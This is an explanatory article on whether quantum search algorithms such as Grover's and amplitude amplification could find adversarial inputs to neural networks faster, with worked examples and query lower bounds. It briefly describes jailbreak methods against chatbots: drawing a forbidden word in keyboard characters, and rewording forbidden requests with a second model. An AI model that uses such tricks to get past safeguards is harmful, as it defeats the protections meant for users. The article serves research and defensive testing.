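# Quantum computing and the search for adversarial inputs to neural networks

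## What is the search for adversarial inputs, and where would a quantum computer come in?

An adversarial input is one chosen to make a neural network give a wrong or forbidden output. The network is a program that turns an image, a sentence or a recording into an answer through long chains of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, which then stay fixed. Networks that do very well on ordinary inputs generally fail on some inputs that look almost the same. Attackers look for these inputs to get past a spam filter or a face scanner, and developers look for them to find weaknesses before release. Both have to search through an enormous number of candidates.

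Search is also a task on which quantum computers have a proven advantage, at least when steps are counted in a particular way. A quantum computer can store a weighted combination of many values, called a superposition, and run a calculation on the whole combination. It could therefore run a neural network on a superposition of all the candidate inputs. But measuring the result returns only one answer, at random, so the computer cannot directly pick out an input that breaks the network. The open question is how much advantage remains, and whether the resources needed to run a neural network on quantum hardware would cancel it out.

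### The formal definition

For a network f and an input x with correct output y, the perturbation budget is the set Δ of changes that an attacker may make to x. An adversarial input, which many papers call an "adversarial example", is x + d, where d is in Δ and f(x + d) differs from y.

For images, the budget usually limits the size of the change, d. Lu, Duan and Deng (2020), in *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, write this limit as ‖d‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ‖d‖ₚ is the p-th root of the sum of |dᵢ|ᵖ over all pixels i. With p = 2, ‖d‖ₚ is straight-line distance, and as p goes to infinity it becomes the largest change to any single pixel. In the standard example, an attacker adds calculated noise, too faint for the eye to notice, to a photograph of a panda, and the network labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence.

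Text needs a different limit on changes, because a letter can't be altered by a small numerical amount. The allowed changes are rewritings that keep the meaning. In an example from the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), a chatbot refuses a request that contains a forbidden word, but supplies the harmful information when the user draws the word with keyboard characters. The failure here is an output that breaks a rule, so automating the search also requires a test of whether a reply breaks that rule.

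Lu and colleagues also state the attacker's problem as maximising L(f(x + d), y) over all d in Δ. L is the loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from the correct one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, while the attacker leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase it. The basic quantum search algorithm uses only a yes-or-no answer to whether the network fails on a given input. The loss is graded, so a classical attacker can use it to see which of two harmless candidates is closer to a failure.

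Even tiny images have too many candidates to try them all. Images in MNIST, a common test dataset of handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels. If each of the 784 pixels may go one step lighter, go one step darker or stay the same, the budget allows 3⁷⁸⁴ combinations, or about 10³⁷⁴.

### Finding one, proving there are none, and estimating how common they are

Let S be the set of changes in Δ on which the network fails. Finding an adversarial input means producing one member of S. Robustness verification means proving that S is empty. Estimating the failure rate means estimating the share of Δ that belongs to S or, more generally, the probability that a randomly drawn change is in S.

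Suppose one change in a million makes the network fail, so the failure rate is 10⁻⁶. Then an adversarial input exists, and no correct verification method will certify the network. A tester who tries a thousand random changes has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failure, but would be wrong to call the network safe.

People make the same mistake with far more sophisticated tests. As NIST recounts, researchers have repeatedly published defences after trying only weak attacks on them, and others then broke those defences with stronger attacks. One group got around 13 defences by designing an attack for each. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of safety. A proof covers every change in the budget, including those nobody has thought of, but it takes a lot of computation. *Quantum Robustness Verification* (2022) describes a search space that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

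Failure rates can sometimes replace such a proof. In randomized smoothing, which NIST lists among the few defences that have held up, the defender adds random noise to the input many times and takes the network's most frequent answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the input, measured by straight-line distance, can alter it. The guarantee applies to the smoothed network and usually holds for only some test inputs. The noise also reduces accuracy.

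### White-box and black-box access

White-box access means having the network's weights. NIST's definition also includes the training data and the network's design, but a search needs the weights most. An attacker can use them to compute the gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, takes many small steps in that direction and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the budget.

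An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Some services return confidence scores along with the answer, while others return only the answer, which gives the attacker less information. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute network and attack it with white-box methods, and the resulting inputs often fool the real target too. NIST uses "gray-box" for access between black-box and white-box, such as knowing a network's design but not its weights.

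Quantum search in its standard form needs white-box access to the target network or to a substitute. To run a network on a superposition of inputs (superposition access), the quantum computer has to carry out the network's arithmetic itself, so someone must have the weights and build them into its program. An ordinary online chatbot takes one message and returns one reply, and a customer's quantum computer cannot turn that exchange into a superposition. White-box access also makes gradients available, so the quantum searcher has to compete with classical attackers in the setting where they are strongest.

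### The quantum ideas the search needs

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the amplitudes α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit returns 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Measurement also destroys the superposition, so measuring the qubit again gives the same result. A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits.

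A quantum computer can run the network on a superposition of all the candidate changes to an input, but a measurement reveals the result for only one of them. Suppose three qubits encode eight candidates, and only 101 makes the network fail. The computer prepares an equal superposition, in which each string has amplitude 1/√8, and runs the network on it once. The register now holds all eight candidates, each paired with a record of whether it makes the network fail. A measurement returns one of these pairs, with a one in eight chance that it is the pair with 101. Picking a candidate at random and testing it on a laptop gives the same odds.

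Any advantage has to come from interference. Amplitudes can be negative or complex as well as positive, so contributions to the same outcome can cancel or reinforce one another. A useful quantum algorithm arranges its operations so that the amplitudes of wrong answers mostly cancel before measurement. Grover's algorithm does this for search, finding one item in an unstructured list of N in a number of steps proportional to √N. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) points out that the method fails easily if the test that recognises the right item is random. Chatbots usually pick their words partly by chance, so a search of this kind would first have to hold those random choices constant.

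That test is the oracle, a circuit that takes a candidate input, runs the network on it and marks the candidate if the network fails. Each use of the oracle counts as one query, even when it runs on a superposition of candidates. Theorists compare search algorithms by counting queries, and the √N above is a query count. It doesn't include the time each query takes, which can differ greatly between a quantum computer and a graphics card.

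The oracle consists of quantum gates, which must be reversible, meaning that their output determines their input. An ordinary AND gate isn't reversible, because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs. The Toffoli gate computes AND reversibly by using a third qubit. It leaves the first two qubits unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1, so a third qubit that starts at 0 ends up holding the AND. Binary addition and multiplication break down into ANDs and simpler operations, so engineers can rewrite an entire neural network as a reversible circuit. The number of Toffoli gates in the circuit is a common measure of the computing resources it needs.

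Present-day qubits are far too unreliable for circuits of that length. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) gives typical error rates of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², compared with roughly 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹³ for classical hardware. If one operation in ten thousand goes wrong, a circuit of ten thousand operations contains one error on average. An ordinary image network performs millions of multiplications, each of which takes dozens of gates. Error correction, the proposed remedy, spreads the information of one reliable qubit over many noisy ones and keeps checking them for faults, which makes the computer much larger and slower. Toffoli gates are especially resource-intensive under the usual schemes, which is why researchers often count them.

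### Three research subjects with one name

Researchers use "quantum adversarial machine learning" and similar names for three subjects. The first is attacks on classifiers that run on quantum computers, where the attacker may need only a laptop. The second is the use of quantum classifiers as a defence, in the hope that they resist adversarial inputs better than classical networks do. The third is the use of quantum computers against classical networks, where the quantum computer does the searching, proving or estimating. Only the third bears on whether a quantum computer could find adversarial inputs faster, and most of the literature is about the other two.

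In an early attack on quantum models, Lu and colleagues simulated quantum classifiers of handwritten digits and of physics data, and fooled them with the same gradient methods that work on classical networks. More recently, *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) reported a multi-stage attack with a demonstration on trapped-ion hardware. The attack used projected gradient descent, which found adversarial versions of 840 out of 1,000 training images within its limit on perturbation size. Both papers used classical search methods to attack quantum models, so neither result is evidence about the speed of a quantum search.

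Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test of quantum models in *SoK*, a critical survey that includes experiments. They simulated small nine-qubit hybrid networks and ran five attacks on them, with a classical network for comparison. The quantum models were much weaker than the classical one against gradient attacks on their inputs, but did better when the attacker corrupted the training labels. On MNIST, the classical network kept half of its accuracy under label corruption, while a shallow quantum model kept 93% of its accuracy. The best quantum model reached 92.6% accuracy on clean digits, against 96.6% for the classical network. A simulated gate error of 1% reduced the quantum model's accuracy to 9.7%, no better than guessing among ten digits.

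Results like these cast doubt on the hope that quantum models could serve as a defence, which West and Tsang (2023), in *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning*, present as a possible new source of quantum advantage. Some evidence supports that hope. In simulations by West, Erfani and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale*, adversarial images made against one classical network also fooled another classical network but largely failed against a quantum classifier. The quantum classifier did badly, however, when the attack used that classifier's own gradients. *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) reported higher robustness than in classical networks, on up to 20 real qubits, and attributed this to hardware noise. Nowmi and colleagues call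 noise an unreliable defence, and their figures suggest this is because it can ruin the model as well as the attack.

Much less has been written about using quantum computers against classical networks. Razavi-Far and colleagues call this area, in which the attacker has a quantum computer and the target is classical, "post-quantum adversarial machine learning", and leave it out of their survey because work on it is scarce. Some of that work is only conceptual. Sen (2026), in *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that quantum optimisation might improve adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial inputs and retrain the network on them with the correct labels. Razavi-Far and colleagues date the area to 2024, which seems a little late if one counts defenders as well as attackers. Two years earlier, *Quantum Robustness Verification* had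 used quantum hardware on classical networks, with an algorithm that splits the proof of robustness between a classical and a quantum machine. The paper claimed to be the first work of its kind and offered the algorithm as a proof of concept, since the hardware could not compete with classical solvers.

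## How would Grover's algorithm find an adversarial input?

Grover's algorithm starts from an equal superposition of all the candidate changes to an input. Each round moves amplitude onto the changes that make the network fail, and after the right number of rounds, a measurement almost certainly returns an adversarial input. Grover introduced the method in *Quantum Mechanics helps in searching for a needle in a haystack*, using the example of a phone directory whose names are in random order. The method works for any yes-or-no condition that a computer can evaluate, including whether the network gets an input wrong.

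### One round, step by step

Suppose an attacker has a network's weights and a photograph x that the network correctly labels y. The attacker writes each change the perturbation budget allows as a string of n bits, which gives N = 2ⁿ candidates. A set of n qubits, called the perturbation register, holds these candidates. The search then runs as follows.

1. The computer applies one simple gate to each qubit of the perturbation register. This turns the all-zero string into an equal superposition of all N strings.
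2. It adds the change to the photograph and runs the network on the result as a reversible circuit. Spare qubits hold the intermediate values, and one answer qubit ends up at 1 if the network's label differs from y.
3. A single gate on the answer qubit flips the sign of every amplitude that goes with a 1.
4. The computer runs the network's circuit backwards. The spare qubits and the answer qubit return to 0, but the minus signs stay.
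5. It reflects every amplitude about the mean. If m is the average of all N amplitudes, an amplitude a becomes 2m − a.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times and then measures the perturbation register, which yields one change d.
7. An ordinary computer runs the network on x + d. If the network gets it right after all, the attacker starts again.

Flipping a sign in step 3 doesn't change any probabilities, because a probability is the square of an amplitude's size. Step 5 turns the difference in sign into a difference in size by reflecting each amplitude about the mean. A negative amplitude is far below the mean, so it moves far above it, while the amplitudes of the harmless candidates move from just above the mean to just below it.

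The search fails without step 4, which programmers call uncomputing. Amplitudes can reinforce or cancel only if they lead to exactly the same final state, so Grover requires the test to leave no trace in the spare qubits. If those qubits kept a different record for each of eight candidates, the reflection could not combine the candidates' amplitudes, and the chance of measuring the failing candidate would stay at one in eight however the computer had marked it. Uncomputing means that each round runs the network's circuit twice, once forwards and once backwards, although theorists count the round as one query.

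Most of the work is in step 2. *Quantum advantage in training binary neural networks* (Liao, Ebler and colleagues, 2018) describes such a circuit for networks whose weights and signals take only two values. Its smallest example is a neuron with two inputs. A controlled-NOT gate, which flips one qubit if another is 1, multiplies each input by its weight, and a Toffoli gate computes whether the neuron fires. A quantum computer cannot copy an unknown quantum state, so each connection to the next layer needs another controlled-NOT gate and a fresh qubit. Liao and colleagues wanted to train networks, so they put the weights in superposition and searched for good ones, though only in numerical simulations. The inputs are also qubits in their circuit, so an attacker could instead fix the weights and put the inputs in superposition.

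The final check has to use the real network because the quantum circuit may round numbers more coarsely than the network does. An attacker who wants a specific wrong label, such as "gibbon" for the panda, only has to change the comparison at the end of step 2. Usually fewer inputs produce that specific label, so the search takes longer.

### Eight candidates by hand

In the three-qubit example, only the string 101 makes the network fail. The arithmetic is easier in units of the starting amplitude, 1/√8, so each candidate starts with an amplitude of 1. The probability of measuring a candidate is the square of its amplitude in these units, divided by eight.

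In the first round, the sign flip changes the amplitude of 101 from 1 to −1, so the mean of the eight amplitudes is (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75. Reflection about the mean then changes the amplitude of 101 to 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and each of the others to 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The chance of measuring 101 rises from 12.5% to 2.5²/8, or 78.1%. Further rounds repeat the same two steps.

| Rounds | Amplitude of 101 | Amplitude of each other string | Chance of measuring 101 |
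|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 78.1% |
| 2 | 2.75 | −0.25 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 1.625 | −0.875 | 33.0% |
| 4 | −0.3125 | −1.0625 | 1.2% |

Two rounds give the best chance of finding 101 and require four runs of the network's circuit. A laptop that tested four different candidates would have a 50% chance of finding it. A third round lowers the quantum search's chance because the harmless amplitudes have become slightly negative. Once the sign flip makes 101's amplitude negative too, the mean falls below zero, and reflecting about a negative mean shrinks the amplitude that the earlier rounds built up. Unlike a classical search, a quantum search can therefore become less likely to succeed if it runs too long, and its progress can't be checked along the way because measuring the register would end the search.

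### The formula behind the table

At any moment, the M failing candidates all share one amplitude and the N − M harmless ones share another, so the state can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. The horizontal axis represents an equal superposition of the harmless candidates, and the vertical axis represents an equal superposition of the failing ones. The arrow has length 1, and the square of its height is the probability of measuring a failing candidate.

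At the start that chance is M/N, so the arrow points at an angle θ above the horizontal, where sin θ = √(M/N). Flipping the sign of the failing candidates mirrors the arrow in the horizontal axis, which takes it from an angle φ to −φ. Reflecting about the mean mirrors it in its own starting direction, which takes −φ to 2θ + φ. Each round therefore turns the arrow upwards by 2θ, and after k rounds it stands at (2k + 1)θ. The chance of success is

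P(k) = sin²((2k + 1)θ).

For one failure among eight inputs, θ is about 20.7 degrees. Two rounds bring the arrow to 103.5 degrees, a little past vertical, and a third takes it farther past, to about 145 degrees.

The square-root speedup in Grover's algorithm comes from this rotation. When failures are rare, θ is close to √(M/N), and the arrow reaches the vertical after about (π/4)√(N/M) rounds. Random guessing adds about M/N to the probability of success with every try, whereas Grover's algorithm adds an almost constant amount to the amplitude with every round. The probability of success is the square of the amplitude, so it grows faster than it does with guessing. A proof shows that no quantum algorithm that uses only the oracle can do much better.

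Boyer, Brassard and colleagues (1996), in *Tight bounds on quantum searching*, derived this formula to fill a practical gap in Grover's original analysis. Grover had shown that some number of rounds below √(2N) gives at least an even chance of success, but did not say what that number was. Running √(2N) rounds succeeds less than 9.5% of the time.

### Twenty pixels

Suppose an attacker picks twenty pixels of a black-and-white image and either flips each one or leaves it alone. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and the perturbation register needs only twenty qubits, though the network's circuit needs many more. If exactly one combination fools the network, θ is about 1/1,024 of a radian, and 804 rounds find it with near certainty. The quantum computer runs the network's circuit 1,608 times, while a classical search that tests the combinations in random order runs the network about 524,000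 times on average.

If sixteen combinations fool the network, 201 rounds are enough, or 402 runs of the circuit. A classical search needs about 62,000 tries on average. The quantum advantage in runs falls from a factor of about 330 to about 150, and it shrinks further as failures become more common. If a quarter of all candidates fail, a single round succeeds with certainty, but a classical search needs only four tries on average.

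An attacker can slightly reduce the average number of rounds by stopping early and starting again after a failure. Boyer and colleagues calculate that 596 rounds find a unique solution among 2²⁰ candidates with probability 84.4%. Repeating runs of that length until one succeeds takes about 706 rounds on average, 12% fewer than the 804 in a full run.

### When nobody knows how many inputs fail

These round counts depend on M, the number of failing candidates, which an attacker rarely knows. A wrong guess can make the search fail. Suppose the attacker runs 804 rounds on the twenty-pixel problem, expecting one failing combination when there are four. The extra adversarial inputs make the arrow turn too far, through almost exactly half a circle, and the chance of success is below one in a million.

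Boyer and colleagues solved this by choosing the number of rounds at random. Their algorithm keeps an upper limit m, which starts at 1. It picks a whole number j from 0 to m − 1, runs j rounds, measures, and checks the result classically. After an unsuccessful attempt, it multiplies m by 6/5, up to a maximum of √N, and tries again from a fresh superposition. Stopping after a random number of rounds leaves the arrow at a random angle, and once m is large enough, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/4. When failing combinations are rare, the expected total is at most about (9/4)√(N/M) rounds. For the twenty pixels, that is about 2,300 rounds with one failing combination and 580 with sixteen. This is less than three times the ideal count for a known M, and it still scales with √(N/M).

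If no combination fails, the algorithm never finds one, so it needs a time limit. Reaching that limit without finding a failure is stronger evidence that none exists than the same number of random classical tests would give. Suppose the attacker makes twenty attempts on the twenty-pixel problem with m at its maximum of 1,024, a total of about 10,000 rounds. If exactly one combination fails, the probability that all twenty attempts miss it is at most 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Ten thousand random classical tests would miss it 99% of the time. The quantum result is still statistical and assumes an error-free machine, so it falls short of robustness verification.

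### The smallest perturbation

An attacker often wants the least noticeable change that makes the network fail, and a developer may want to find the same change to measure how fragile the network is. *A quantum algorithm for finding the minimum* (Dürr and Høyer, 1996) adapts Grover search to find the lowest value in an unsorted table. Either of them can use this method by giving each change that causes a failure a value equal to its size, and each harmless change a value larger than any of those.

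The algorithm picks a candidate at random and uses its value as a threshold. The oracle marks only candidates with values below the threshold, and the search for an unknown number of solutions returns one of them at random. That candidate sets the new threshold, and the process repeats. The first threshold will usually come from a harmless change, so the first successful search finds some adversarial input, and later searches find smaller and smaller ones. On average, each new threshold roughly halves the number of remaining candidates. Searching a million distinct values would take about thirteen changes of threshold.

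Dürr and Høyer prove that 22.5√N + 1.4(log₂N)² steps suffice to find the minimum with probability at least 1/2, where a step is one Grover round or a comparable piece of preparation. For the twenty pixels, this comes to 23,600 steps. Running the algorithm ten times and keeping the best result raises the guaranteed probability to 99.9%. The number of steps still grows as √N, but the constant in front is nearly thirty times larger than when exactly one solution is known to exist, which matters for small searches.

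A classical tester looking for the smallest change that makes the network fail can compute the size of each change without running the network, so it can try the smallest changes first and stop at the first failure. The quantum method is more useful when the tester has to run the network to get the value being optimized, for instance when an attacker wants the change that produces the highest loss.

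### Starting from better guesses

So far every candidate has started with the same amplitude, as if the attacker knew nothing about where failures lie. Real attackers know a good deal about where to look. For example, projected gradient descent may succeed from one in a hundred random starting points on a network where random noise would succeed less than once in a billion tries.

Amplitude amplification builds that knowledge into the search. The survey *Quantum algorithms* (2023) describes it as a generalisation of Grover's algorithm that boosts the success probability of any quantum subroutine whose success the computer can check. Brassard, Høyer and colleagues (2000), in *Quantum Amplitude Amplification and Estimation*, replace the uniform starting state with the output of a guessing procedure A, which may be any quantum circuit without intermediate measurements. If measuring A's output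 would give a good answer with probability a, k rounds raise the probability to sin²((2k + 1)θ), this time with sin²θ = a. The only change within each round is that the computer runs A backwards, flips the sign of the all-zero state, and runs A forwards again in place of the reflection about the mean.

Suppose a guessing procedure finds an adversarial input once in 10,000 tries. Repeating it classically takes 10,000 tries on average. Here θ is about 0.01, so 78 rounds of Grover's algorithm bring the success probability above 99.9%. This takes 157 uses of the procedure, one to prepare the starting state and two in each round. These counts are the same whether the perturbation budget contains a million possible changes or 10³⁷⁴, provided that the procedure still finds an adversarial input once in 10,000 tries.

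Brassard and colleagues convert a classical attack into such a procedure by treating it as a function of its random seed. Each seed always produces the same guess, so the quantum computer puts the seeds in superposition, runs the attack on all of them, and marks the seeds whose guesses fool the network. For projected gradient descent, the seed would fix the random starting point. For an attack on a chatbot, it could fix the choices of a second language model that rewords a forbidden request. The target's own random choices would be held constant, as in any Grover search. If the classical attack needs T tries on average, the quantum version needs a number proportional to √T.

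A serious attacker would want this version of quantum search. Brassard and colleagues note that good heuristics often beat a plain Grover search, whose quadratic speedup is only over brute force. However, amplification requires a quantum circuit that contains the whole attack, including every gradient step, and runs it both forwards and backwards. The gain is also small when the attack already succeeds often. If projected gradient descent succeeds from one starting point in four, amplification reaches certainty with three uses of the procedure, while classical repetition needs four tries on average. Standard attacks on an undefended image network usually succeed within a few tries, so amplification would gain almost nothing there. It would help most against networks so well defended that the best classical attack succeeds only rarely.

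### Testing ordinary software the same way

The most developed plan for using Grover search to find failures in classical programs comes from software engineering. In *Using Quantum Computers to Speed Up Dynamic Testing of Software*, Miranskyy (2022) proposes converting the program into a quantum circuit, counting the inputs that cause errors, and then retrieving those inputs. To convert the program, the tester writes all its inputs as one string of bits and wraps the program in code that returns 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A program that takes a 64-bit integer and a three-character string has 88 bits of input, or 2⁸⁸ combinations. Quantum counting, a relative of Grover's algorithm, then estimates the number of failing inputs, K, which determines how many rounds the search needs.

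Miranskyy tried the search on a toy program that takes a two-bit integer and a true-or-false value, with bugs planted in two of its eight input combinations. The two failing inputs had the highest probabilities both in simulation and on a five-qubit IBM machine, although noise lowered their probabilities on the real device. The paper states that this case takes two rounds, which is probably a slip. When one in four inputs fails, one round finds a failing input with certainty, and a second would lower the chance to 25%, the same as guessing.

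The paper compares a running time proportional to N for exhaustive classical testing with one proportional to √(N/K)/ε for the quantum method, where ε is the relative error allowed in the count. That comparison is fair for finding one failing input, which is all an attacker needs. A developer who wants to retrain the network on its failures needs many, but each search returns only one of the K failures at random, and repeats become common as the developer collects them. By Miranskyy's formula, collecting 100 different failing inputs takes about 519 searches on average. In the twenty-pixel problem, that would take about 41,500 rounds, or 83,000 runs of the network's circuit, compared with 1,048,576 runs to test every input classically.

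Miranskyy acknowledges several obstacles. Qiskit, the programming toolkit used in the experiment, could convert only logical operations on single bits into quantum circuits, so the toy program needed rewriting by hand. Other tools could convert more, including one that compiled addition and multiplication of whole numbers, but converting an arbitrary program still needed more work. The best IBM machine of the time executed 1,419 layers of gates per second. A program with a loop whose length depends on its input could take exponentially long to run in superposition, because the circuit must allow for the longest case. The quantum computer also cannot call an outside database or web service, so the tester has to build an imitation of it into the circuit.

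Neural networks avoid some of these problems. An image classifier performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every input, calls no outside service, and returns a label that is easy to compare with the right one. In these respects it suits the scheme better than most software, and much better than a chatbot that browses the web or runs other programs. Even a classifier is difficult, though, because it is very large and the oracle has to include every multiplication.

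### What researchers have proposed and run

Nobody appears to have published a run of Grover search for adversarial inputs on a neural network of practical size. The closest thing to a direct proposal is a short extension at the end of *Global Optimum Search in Quantum Deep Learning*, a paper about training by Chu, Bhojraj and Huang (2020). They use amplitude amplification to look for weights that give a low loss on many training examples. They then suggest fixing the weights and searching for perturbations that raise the loss, which they say would take a number of steps proportional to √|X|, where X is the set of possible inputs.

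The suggestion is sound in outline, but Chu and colleagues give no circuit for the network, no gate count and no simulation of the attack. Their method is also wasteful because it searches all of X and has the oracle check the limit on perturbation size, so most of the amplitude starts on changes that the attacker may not make. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible MNIST images with 256 shades of grey, but only about 10³⁷⁴ ways to change a given image by at most one shade per pixel. If only one of these allowed changes fooled the network, searching all images would take on the order of 10⁹⁴⁴ rounds, while searching only the allowed changes would take about 10¹⁸⁷. The smaller search is still impossible, but the reduction shows why the choice of guessing procedure matters much more than Grover's square-root speedup.

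Hardware demonstrations of the search are still very small. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) ran a three-qubit Grover search on a 133-qubit IBM machine, marking the strings 101 and 110, the same two that Miranskyy had planted three years earlier. The experiment was meant to show how tampering with a quantum compiler could corrupt a result, not to run the largest possible search. But the paper also states that Grover's algorithm cannot solve practical problems on current quantum computers, and it uses the algorithm as a test case partly because small amounts of noise easily disrupt it.

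## Can a quantum computer explore every possible input at once?

A quantum computer can run a network on a superposition of every candidate input, but it still needs about √N queries to find one failing candidate among N. No quantum algorithm that learns about the network only by running it can do better. For realistic perturbation budgets, √N can still be too many queries to run. This limit has not been proven for quantum algorithms that exploit the network's internal structure.

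### How people make the claim

The boldest version of this claim comes from security marketing. In *Quantum Threats to Machine Learning*, Kirkwood (2025), chief information security officer at the security software company Exabeam, writes that quantum optimisation could let attackers generate adversarial inputs "exponentially faster". He adds that "Every test, every tweak, every iteration could happen in parallel". He names no algorithm that would do this and cites no result. His advice, which includes adversarial training and regular attack exercises, makes sense with or without quantum computers.

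Similar wording appears in academic work. Dozier, Beltran and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Applying Quantum Computing to Network Verification*, use Grover's algorithm to check networks of routers and cables, for example by searching for a message header that would send a packet through more than 100 routers. They write that the algorithm can "simultaneously evaluate all possible" cases. Unlike Kirkwood, they also say that the speedup is only quadratic, and they attribute the remaining work to extracting an answer.

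"Extracting" suggests that the first run has already produced all the results and the computer only has to read them out. In fact, every round runs the checking circuit again on amplitudes that the previous round has changed. The running times in the report show the difference. Dozier and colleagues assume that a check takes 10 milliseconds classically and one second on a quantum computer. With a 32-bit input and one failing case, the classical search takes about 250 days and the quantum search about 18 hours. With 48 bits, the quantum search takes 194 days. If the computer really obtained all the answers at once, sixteen more bits would hardly matter, but here they multiply the time by 256. (For the classical search at 48 bits, the report gives just under 450,000 years, which looks ten times too high: 2⁴⁷ checks of 10 milliseconds take about 45,000 years.)

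The most careful version is in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), an essay by Spiropulu, a Caltech physicist, and Neven, the head of Google's quantum computing laboratory. They write that n qubits can represent 2ⁿ values and that "all these values can be processed or updated in a single operational step", but add that a user can exchange only a comparatively small number of bits with the machine, a number that grows polynomially with the machine's size. Their table of quantum algorithms lists a quadratic speedup for Grover's algorithm in searching data and finding rare events, though they warn that the advantage takes long running times to appear. In optimisation, they list proven speedups beyond quadratic only for very specific problems, which leaves little support for Kirkwood's claim.

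### What one query achieves

A classical program that flips n coins can end up with any of 2ⁿ strings, but we wouldn't say it tries every string at once. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) compares quantum computers to such programs and identifies interference as the difference. *The Quantum Frontier* (2012) states that "By itself, quantum parallelism is useless", but the same passage says it may help when the user wants only one or a few outputs, as an attacker looking for a single adversarial input does.

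Bennett and colleagues calculate how much one quantum query helps. Suppose a tester has to distinguish a network that never fails from one that fails on a single unknown candidate out of 2ⁿ, without ever raising a false alarm. One classical test detects the failure with probability 1/2ⁿ, while one quantum query on an equal superposition, followed by a suitable measurement, detects it with probability about 4/2ⁿ. In the twenty-pixel problem, the chance rises from one in a million to four in a million.

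The improvement is small because the query flips the sign of only one amplitude in a million. The resulting state is almost identical to the one a network with no failures would produce, so no measurement can reliably tell them apart. A bigger difference would require more amplitude on the failing candidate before the query, and the tester doesn't know which candidate that is.

After k queries, a classical search has a k/2ⁿ chance of detection, while a quantum search has a chance of about 4k²/2ⁿ, as long as k is small compared with √(2ⁿ).

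### Why the search needs about √N queries

Bennett and colleagues also proved that no quantum algorithm can improve on this growth by more than a constant factor. *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) points out that this proof established that Grover's algorithm was optimal before anyone had discovered it.

*Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* (Zalka, 2008) gives the version that is easiest to follow. It compares two runs of the same algorithm, one with a network that never fails and one with a network that fails only on candidate y. The algorithm can identify y only if the two runs end in clearly different states.

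1. Take the run on the network that never fails. Just before each query, every candidate has a weight, which is the probability that a measurement would find the computer about to test that candidate. The weights for one query add up to 1. Over T queries they add up to T, so each of the N candidates receives T/N on average.
2. Now switch to the network that fails on y. At each query, the switch affects only the part of the state that is testing y. If y has weight w at that query, the switch moves the state by a distance of at most 2√w.
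3. Between queries, the algorithm performs the same operations in both runs. Quantum operations preserve the distance between two states, so these steps cannot widen the gap.
4. After T queries, the gap is therefore at most the sum of the 2√w terms. The square of a sum of T numbers is at most T times the sum of their squares, so the squared gap is at most 4T times the total weight on y.
5. The average total weight is T/N, so the squared gap, averaged over all possible positions of y, is at most 4T²/N.
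6. Identifying y with near certainty requires an average squared gap of about 2. This means that T must be at least about √(N/2).

For the twenty-pixel problem, the argument gives a minimum of 724 queries, and Grover's algorithm uses 804. An algorithm that puts more weight on some candidates has to take that weight from others, and the failure could be among those. If M failing candidates lie at random positions, their total weight averages MT/N, and the same steps give a minimum proportional to √(N/M).

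The argument also implies that a failed quantum search can rule out very little. Suppose an algorithm runs T queries on a network with no failures, and the network is then changed so that one candidate fails. Bennett and colleagues show that this change could alter the algorithm's chance of reporting a failure by a third or more for at most 338T² candidates. With a million queries, that is at most 3.4 × 10¹⁴ candidates. The one-shade budget for an MNIST digit contains about 10³⁷⁴, so a failure at almost any of them would go unnoticed.

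### No faster black-box search, and little gain from more machines

The six steps show that at least 724 queries are needed, slightly fewer than the 804 that Grover's algorithm uses. Zalka closed this gap by tightening step 4, which adds up the shifts as if they all pointed in the same direction. Quantum states have length 1, so they move along an arc, and the shifts point in somewhat different directions. With this correction, he proved that Grover's algorithm gives the highest possible chance of success for any number of queries up to about (π/4)√N. *Exact quantum lower bound for Grover's problem* (2008) gives a second proof and credits Zalka with the first.

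On the twenty-pixel problem, for example, Grover's algorithm has a 3.8% chance of finding the failing combination after 100 queries, compared with about 0.01% for 100 random classical tests. No other quantum algorithm can do better with 100 queries, on average over every combination that could be the failing one. Any further improvement has to come from queries that take less computation or from knowledge about the network.

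Adding machines speeds up a quantum search less than it speeds up a classical one. Zalka considered S quantum computers that each run T queries and can share quantum states with one another. He proved that the number of candidates they can search is proportional to only ST², rather than the S²T² they could search if their efforts combined perfectly. They could achieve the same scaling by dividing up the candidates and working separately. For a fixed number of candidates, S quantum machines therefore reduce the search time by a factor of √S, while S classical machines reduce it by a factor of S.

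Suppose an attacker may flip any of forty pixels and only one combination works. A single quantum computer needs about 824,000 rounds, while a single classical machine needs an average of 550 billion tests, so the quantum advantage in queries is a factor of about 670,000. If each side has 10,000 machines, each quantum computer needs about 8,200 rounds and each classical machine about 55 million tests, so the advantage falls to about 6,700. Searching in parallel therefore helps the classical attacker more, and graphics cards will probably always be much easier to buy in large numbers than quantum computers.

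It also undermines the idea of running every test in parallel. If all the queries happen at once, T is 1, and the number of machines has to grow in proportion to N, as in a classical search. Grover's speedup depends on running the rounds one after another.

### How large are the search spaces?

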